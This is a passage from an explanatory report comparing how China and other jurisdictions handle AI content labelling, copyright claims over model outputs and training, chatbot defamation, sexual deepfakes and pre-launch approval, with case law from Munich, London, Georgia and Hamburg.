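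It may also be hard to comply with. A developer that trained on billions of images may be unable to prove that a particular image of a fox was not among them, especially if it bought the data from someone else. A website like Tab doesn't have records of the training data, so the illustrator may need to sue the developer as well.

Developers of free open-source software get more lenient treatment. A court can find them not liable if they provided code modules for free and publicly explained the modules' functions and security risks, according to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). The drafters reasoned that such developers earn nothing from the licence and have little control over later users. The same could be true of someone who releases a complete trained model for free, but the exemption refers to "code modules", so it may not cover a complete model. Fang also wants clearer limits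 on the exemptions for open and closed models.

A provider might therefore be liable for drawing the fox even if it had received no notice, but might have to pay for a false accusation only after receiving one. There is some justification for this difference, because developers choose their training data and can check for well-known characters before launch, whereas nobody can list every falsehood a model might invent about every person. But Li's reputation is worth at least as much to her as the fox is to the illustrator. The illustrator also benefits from a specific rule on disclosing training records, while Li has to rely on the general rules of evidence.

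The gap may be smaller in practice, since two months after the Opinions, Judge Tang Ruoyu of the Jinshan court still described copyright damages as depending on notice.

### Users who publish what AI produces

Article 7 makes users liable when they maliciously induce a model to produce harmful content. But many users are careless rather than malicious, and post a false answer they got to an honest question.

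The Beijing ruling of March 2026 on videos about a dead livestreaming host (reported by China Daily in July) is stricter about publication, because it requires users to verify AI-generated content before publishing it. Wu Jiao, the presiding judge, said that users cannot avoid responsibility for the content's truth and legality by pointing out that AI made it.

If the first patient had posted the answer about Li on social media, she would probably not count as malicious under Article 7. She could still be liable under the Beijing court's reasoning, because she would have published a serious accusation without checking it. Li might then have a claim against her even before the provider received a notice.

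The amount of checking a court expects of users should depend on who they are and who their audience is. Article 3 allows for this by making users' ability to foresee and control the harm a factor. A court can fairly expect a blogger with a million followers to look for a judgment or a news report before calling a dentist a criminal, but it would be harsh to demand the same of a worried patient who asks a friend whether the AI's answer is true.

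The Opinions add another possible claim in cases like the livestreaming host's. Article 4 allows close relatives to sue if someone makes an unauthorised digital likeness of a dead person and this harms the dead person's name, likeness or reputation.

Article 12 sets a separate copyright rule for users, who infringe if they knew or should have known of an earlier work, used AI to generate something substantially similar, and have no defence such as fair use. A user who typed "Ultraman" would find it difficult to deny knowing the character, while one who asked for a friendly fox would have a much better defence, even if the picture happened to match an illustrator's earlier work.

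### What the court left open

The court deliberately left two copyright questions unanswered, including whether AI-generated content can be a protected work. In a commentary that 第一财经 describes, the drafters explain that a work needs a human creator, originality and a definite form of expression. They found too little agreement among judges and scholars on whether AI output can meet these conditions.

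The other is whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted works without permission. Supporters told the drafters that training resembles human learning, usually doesn't reproduce the works, and would be far too expensive if developers had to find every owner. Opponents replied that models sometimes reproduce works or compete with them, that commercial training should be treated differently from other training, and that the Copyright Law's list of permitted uses doesn't cover training.

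Some of these disputes may reach higher courts sooner than usual. The Opinions encourage higher courts to take over cases that affect major interests or could establish a rule, according to People's Court Daily.

The unanswered question about training also affects claims over outputs. A developer accused of copying the fox may have to disclose its training data to defend itself under Article 12. If the records show that the developer used thousands of other artists' drawings without permission, it may defeat the claim over the fox but give those artists evidence for a separate lawsuit.

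## How far other countries require the same

Labelling is the Chinese duty with the closest equivalents abroad. The European Union, California, South Korea and India all had labelling rules in force by December 2026. Foreign courts are still working out who is responsible when a model's output copies a copyrighted character or falsely states that someone committed a crime, and they disagree about as much as the courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou do. None of these places requires a chatbot to pass a test on political content before launch.

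### Labels in the European Union and California

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must label AI-generated audio, images, video and text with marks that software can detect. Organisations that use an AI system ("deployers") must tell people when they publish a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* gave providers until 2 December to add the marks if their generator was on the market before 2 August.

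A code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

Providers that sign generally have to use two kinds of mark, which IPTC, a standards body for the news media, describes as digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. China requires metadata but leaves the digital signature optional and only encourages watermarks. Signatories must also offer a free way to check whether content came from their system. They have to make these detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that fact-checkers don't have to try each company's tool in turn.

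The code is also stricter on text than the Chinese rules. According to the law firm Freshfields, the code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. China's hidden label belongs in a file's metadata, so a chatbot answer that nobody exports can't contain one. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) describes China as encouraging, but not requiring, hidden labels for text.

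China requires more of ordinary users than the EU does. The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a man fakes a video of Ms Li's arrest out of spite, Article 50 doesn't require him to label it, though he may still be liable for defaming her. In China, he has to declare when posting the video that it was made with AI.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the act covers images, video and audio, and at first applied only to services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Providers had to give the public a detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure, which included the provider's name, the AI system's version and the creation date (*Media Integrity and Authentication*, 2026). They also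 had to offer users the option of a visible label. In China, content that could mislead has a visible label by default, and users have to ask for a file without it.

California removed the threshold less than two months after it took effect. SB 1000, enacted on 30 September and effective immediately, extended the law to anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in the state. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it also rewrote the duties on detection and provenance, and those of companies that license someone else's system.

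Penalties in the EU and California are easier to identify than China's, since the Labelling Measures contain none of their own. Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, puts the maximum EU fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so one non-compliant product would incur $500,000 in penalties after 100 days.

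### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and must label its outputs. For ordinary outputs, a machine-readable mark is enough if the company also informs the user at least once. For realistic fake sound, images or video, the label must be one that people can clearly recognise. The government promised at least a year without fines, so this grace period was still running in late 2026.

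India's amended internet rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic audio or video must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with an identifier. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether they used AI and check the answer by technical means. This arrangement closely resembles China's. The government dropped a draft requirement that the label cover at least 10% of the picture. The amendment also cut the deadline for removing unlawful content from 36 hours after an official order to three.

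| | Hidden mark | Visible label | Private users |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Metadata in every file | On content that could mislead | Must declare AI content |
| EU | On audio, images, video and text | On deepfakes and some public-interest text | No duty under Article 50 |
| California, August 2026 | On images, video and audio | Provider offers it as an option | No duty |
| South Korea | Can replace a visible label on ordinary outputs | On realistic fakes | No duty |
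| India | On audio and visual content, where feasible | On realistic audio and visual content | Must declare on large platforms |

### Could one label satisfy everyone?

A single file could satisfy most of these rules, but it would need more than one label inside it.

The leading candidate for a common format is C2PA, an open standard from a coalition of technology and media companies. It uses the kind of digital signature that the Chinese standard reserves space for, but C2PA's signature covers the picture as well as the metadata. Each later edit can add a new signed record that refers to the previous one. Neither the EU nor California requires C2PA by name, but IPTC considers it the only technology that fits the EU code's description of signed metadata. Katz, who works for a company that builds provenance tools, considers it the leading option for both laws.

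A company that offers an image generator in Paris, Los Angeles and Shanghai could meet much of what the EU code and California require with a watermark and a C2PA record containing its name, the system version and the date. For Shanghai, it would also have to add the separate "AIGC" field that the Chinese standard prescribes, including a number for each picture. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* (2025) notes that no globally recognised system for numbering content exists, although existing metadata fields could hold such a number.

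When someone uploads the picture to a Chinese platform, the platform has to write its own name into the AIGC field. That changes a file the provider has already signed, so the signature may fail as it would after tampering. The platform could fix this by adding its own signed record, but the Chinese standard doesn't require signatures. The categories also differ, because C2PA records whether content came from a camera, from AI or from a mixture of the two, and has no obvious category for China's "suspected" AI content.

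Visible labels are harder to reuse across countries, because a viewer in Paris may not understand a Chinese caption and the EU has designed its own icons. A company would probably choose the label based on the user's location.

There are also commercial reasons to doubt that one label will spread everywhere. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the providers that signed the code. Lenovo signed too, but Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent are not on the list. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to providers that offer systems in the EU wherever they are based, so not signing doesn't exempt them from Article 50. Katz expects many companies to apply the strictest standard to all their output because running separate versions is inconvenient. But ByteDance already runs separate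 versions, and Article 50 would let its overseas service Seedance 2.0 keep omitting the visible mark by default as long as the hidden marks remain.

### Copied lyrics, photographs and film characters

In November 2025, two European courts, ruling a week apart, reached opposite conclusions on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on.

The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced when users simply asked for them. The Munich Regional Court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself copying. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rejecting the argument that users had made the copies by typing the prompts. The judgment was open to appeal.

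The Munich ruling is close to the Guangzhou Ultraman ruling, in which the user also supplied little more than a name. But the Munich court went further by treating a song memorised in the model as an infringement even if nobody ever sees it. Tab, the defendant in Guangzhou, could comply with the order against it by filtering prompts and pictures. If the Munich view is upheld, filtering won't be enough.

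In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over outputs, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, and its claim over training, because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this because the model's weights do not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim over early versions that reproduced its watermark. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model is an infringing copy.

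Five months later, the Shanghai appeal court agreed with the London court in its Medusa ruling, finding no copy of the pictures inside the LoRA file. Stability's filter ended the London claim over outputs before the court could rule on it, while Tab's imperfect filter only reduced its damages.

The American cases most like Ultraman are the film studios' suits against Midjourney, an image generator. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Their complaints include pictures of Darth Vader, the Minions and Batman that Midjourney produced from short prompts. The studios argue that Midjourney could block their characters, since it already blocks violence and nudity. Midjourney relies on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and points to its terms, which make users responsible for infringement. Neither case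 had produced a ruling on these arguments by the end of 2025.

The studios' argument about existing filters resembles the Hangzhou court's reasoning that Tentacle's later safeguards proved it could have acted earlier. But American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, about a hundred times what Tab paid in total. This matters to Chinese companies too, because the three studios sued the Shanghai company MiniMax in California in September 2025 over its video generator. A provider that owes a few thousand dollars in China for a picture of a superhero could therefore owe far more for the same picture in California.

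### Invented accusations, and whether notice matters

OpenAI won the first American defamation case against a chatbot's developer to reach a judgment. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzlement. Walters, who had never asked OpenAI for a correction, sued in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The court found that no reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings and the journalist's own doubts. It also found that OpenAI had not been negligent and that Walters had suffered no loss.

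The reasoning is closer to the Hangzhou court's dismissal of Liang's claim over the non-existent campus than to the Nanjing ruling against Baidu. In this case and Liang's, the provider had warned users, the false answer misled nobody for long, and the claimant could not prove harm. The Nanjing case is more like the American case of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator whom Microsoft's Bing confused with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name. Battle sued in 2023, but the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so there was no public ruling on who is responsible for such a mix-up.

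Notice matters in American law, though for a different reason than in China. Under Article 7 of the Supreme People's Court's Opinions, a provider becomes liable by ignoring a notice. In the United States, a public figure has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and a complaint is one of the few ways to give a company that knowledge. The activist Robby Starbuck made this argument against Meta, saying that its chatbot kept linking him to the Capitol riot for months after he had complained. Meta settled in August 2025, which left the argument untested. Unlike Chinese law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a forum from defamation claims over other people's posts even after notice. Whether it covers text that a company's own model generates is unsettled.

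German courts have treated search suggestions and chatbot output differently. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that Google was responsible for defamatory search suggestions once someone had told it about them. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an injunction against xAI after its chatbot, Grok, posted a false claim about the funding of the campaign group Campact. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement, so whether anyone had notified xAI was not the deciding issue. German law, like Article 995 of China's Civil Code, allows a court to order a defendant to stop spreading a falsehood without proof that the defendant was at fault.

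Li Xiaoliang, the Nanjing lawyer, would probably have done better in Hamburg than in Georgia. A Hamburg court could have granted him an order quickly, whereas an American court would have considered whether anyone believed the accusation.

Europeans can also complain to a data protection authority, because EU law requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, complained in March 2025 with help from the campaign group noyb after ChatGPT said he had murdered his children. A regulator can order a correction whether or not anyone else saw the answer, so this route avoids the problem of establishing publication in Cheng Xiao's account of defamation in China.

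The EU has moved further from China on product liability. A new directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data, so it wouldn't have helped Liang, who claimed a financial loss, or Li Xiaoliang, whose reputation was harmed. It could help someone who has a breakdown because of a companion chatbot, but her lawyer would still have to overcome the directive's statement that information is not itself a product. A claim over a talking toy in China faces much the same difficulty.

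### Approval before launch

The EU has no equivalent of China's filing process for a general chatbot. It requires assessments of some high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, before they go on sale, but it has postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

The AI Act instead puts continuing duties on the developers of general-purpose models, who must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than a certain amount of computation, must also notify the Commission, test the model with adversarial prompts, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A separate code of practice from 2025 lists the risks to examine as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control,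 cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

China's filing tests don't require questions on most of these dangers, so a model could pass them after barely being examined for what matters under the EU rules. But Chinese officials see a model before the public does, whereas the EU rules let a company release one without prior approval.

American governments have much less room to control outputs. The First Amendment would almost certainly prevent a ban on answers that "harm the nation's image", and it also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* describes a trade group's challenge to compulsory mental health warnings on social media, which the group says would force services to "act as a mouthpiece" for the state. AI labels are open to a similar objection, though they are more plainly factual. Disclosure rules can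 survive, however. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to suspend a California law requiring AI companies to disclose what is in their training data, and that xAI appealed.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. This gives companies a financial reason to adjust their models, but those that don't can still offer them to the public.

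### Sexual deepfakes

The EU rule closest to China's duty to prevent certain outputs took effect on 2 December 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It bans apps built to undress people in images outright, and bans general image generators if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

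The regulation's preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports from the public. A provider's measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such pictures or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The European rule is stricter on this point than the Guangzhou court's order against Tab, which covered only normal prompts.

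US federal law deals with the same harm after publication. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. In a survey of synthetic media laws, Starling Lab (2026) found in May that this was the only such obligation Congress had enacted.

### Are the systems converging?

In Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, Jin Bo, of a police research institute, calls labelling AI-generated content an international norm and cites the EU's AI Act. Zhang Zhen, an engineer at China's internet emergency response centre, presents the Chinese measures as a "Chinese solution" that other countries can use to make AI traceable. Foerg describes the Ultraman judgment as a lesson for AI companies all over the world and the Interim Measures as effectively China's analogue of the AI Act.

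The best evidence that other countries require the same is how often lawmakers and judges ask whether the company took sensible precautions. The Hangzhou court asked this in Liang's case, the Georgia court asked it about ChatGPT, and the EU now asks it about sexual deepfakes. Complaint channels are also becoming more common because nobody can check every output in advance. A company that runs a working complaint channel, tests its model and records what it did will be in a better position in all of these places.

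Foerg's comparison with the AI Act is less convincing. The Act covers hiring software and medical devices, which the Interim Measures mostly do not cover, and it has no comparable list of banned political content.

Opponents of the convergence view base their argument on that list. Freedom House, an American group that monitors civil liberties, has treated China's chatbot rules as an extension of the country's online censorship. On this view, the shared terms "safety" and "responsibility" obscure different purposes. Both the EU and China limit what companies may do to people, but China also limits what people may learn about their government. Labels can differ in purpose too. C2PA lets signers use pseudonyms and remove sensitive details, partly to protect journalists' sources. China's metadata doesn't name the user, but it identifies the provider and the platform, whose records can lead the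 police to an account holder. Those records help police find the man who faked Ms Li's arrest, and would work equally well for finding someone who made a satirical video about an official.

Critics also object that "reasonable precautions" means little if judges can't rule against the state on what is reasonable. China's constitution protects courts from interference by government departments, organisations and individuals, but not from the Communist Party's leadership. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, publicly rejected judicial independence as an erroneous Western idea. Chinese officials would answer that Party leadership keeps the law consistent and in the public interest.

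Both sides are right about different cases. Chinese judges have ruled against Baidu, one of the country's largest technology companies, and their careful reasoning on voices and LoRAs could be useful to a foreign lawyer. But an independent court would matter most in deciding whether a regulator may punish a provider for its chatbot's true answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and those disputes, all between private parties, did not raise that question.

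### China's proposals for international rules

China has promoted its principles abroad since October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative calls for testing systems according to their risk, keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries a larger say. It also calls for companies that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve. In July 2025 the government followed with an action plan and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. China has since ratified the organization's founding agreement.

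Another plan, on AI ethics, came out at a conference in July 2026. According to Xinhua, it calls on countries to govern AI throughout its life cycle and to match controls to the level of risk, in light of their "national conditions". China will encourage companies along the supply chain to clarify who is responsible for what. This clarity would help a website like Tab, which was held responsible for a model it could not change.

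These proposals are easy to sign because they emphasize sovereignty and national conditions. A government could accept them and still either require or forbid a political content test. They could help with practical matters on which countries already broadly agree, such as getting Chinese metadata and C2PA signatures to work in the same file. They offer no way to settle disputes over censorship, because they let each state decide what its own chatbots may say.
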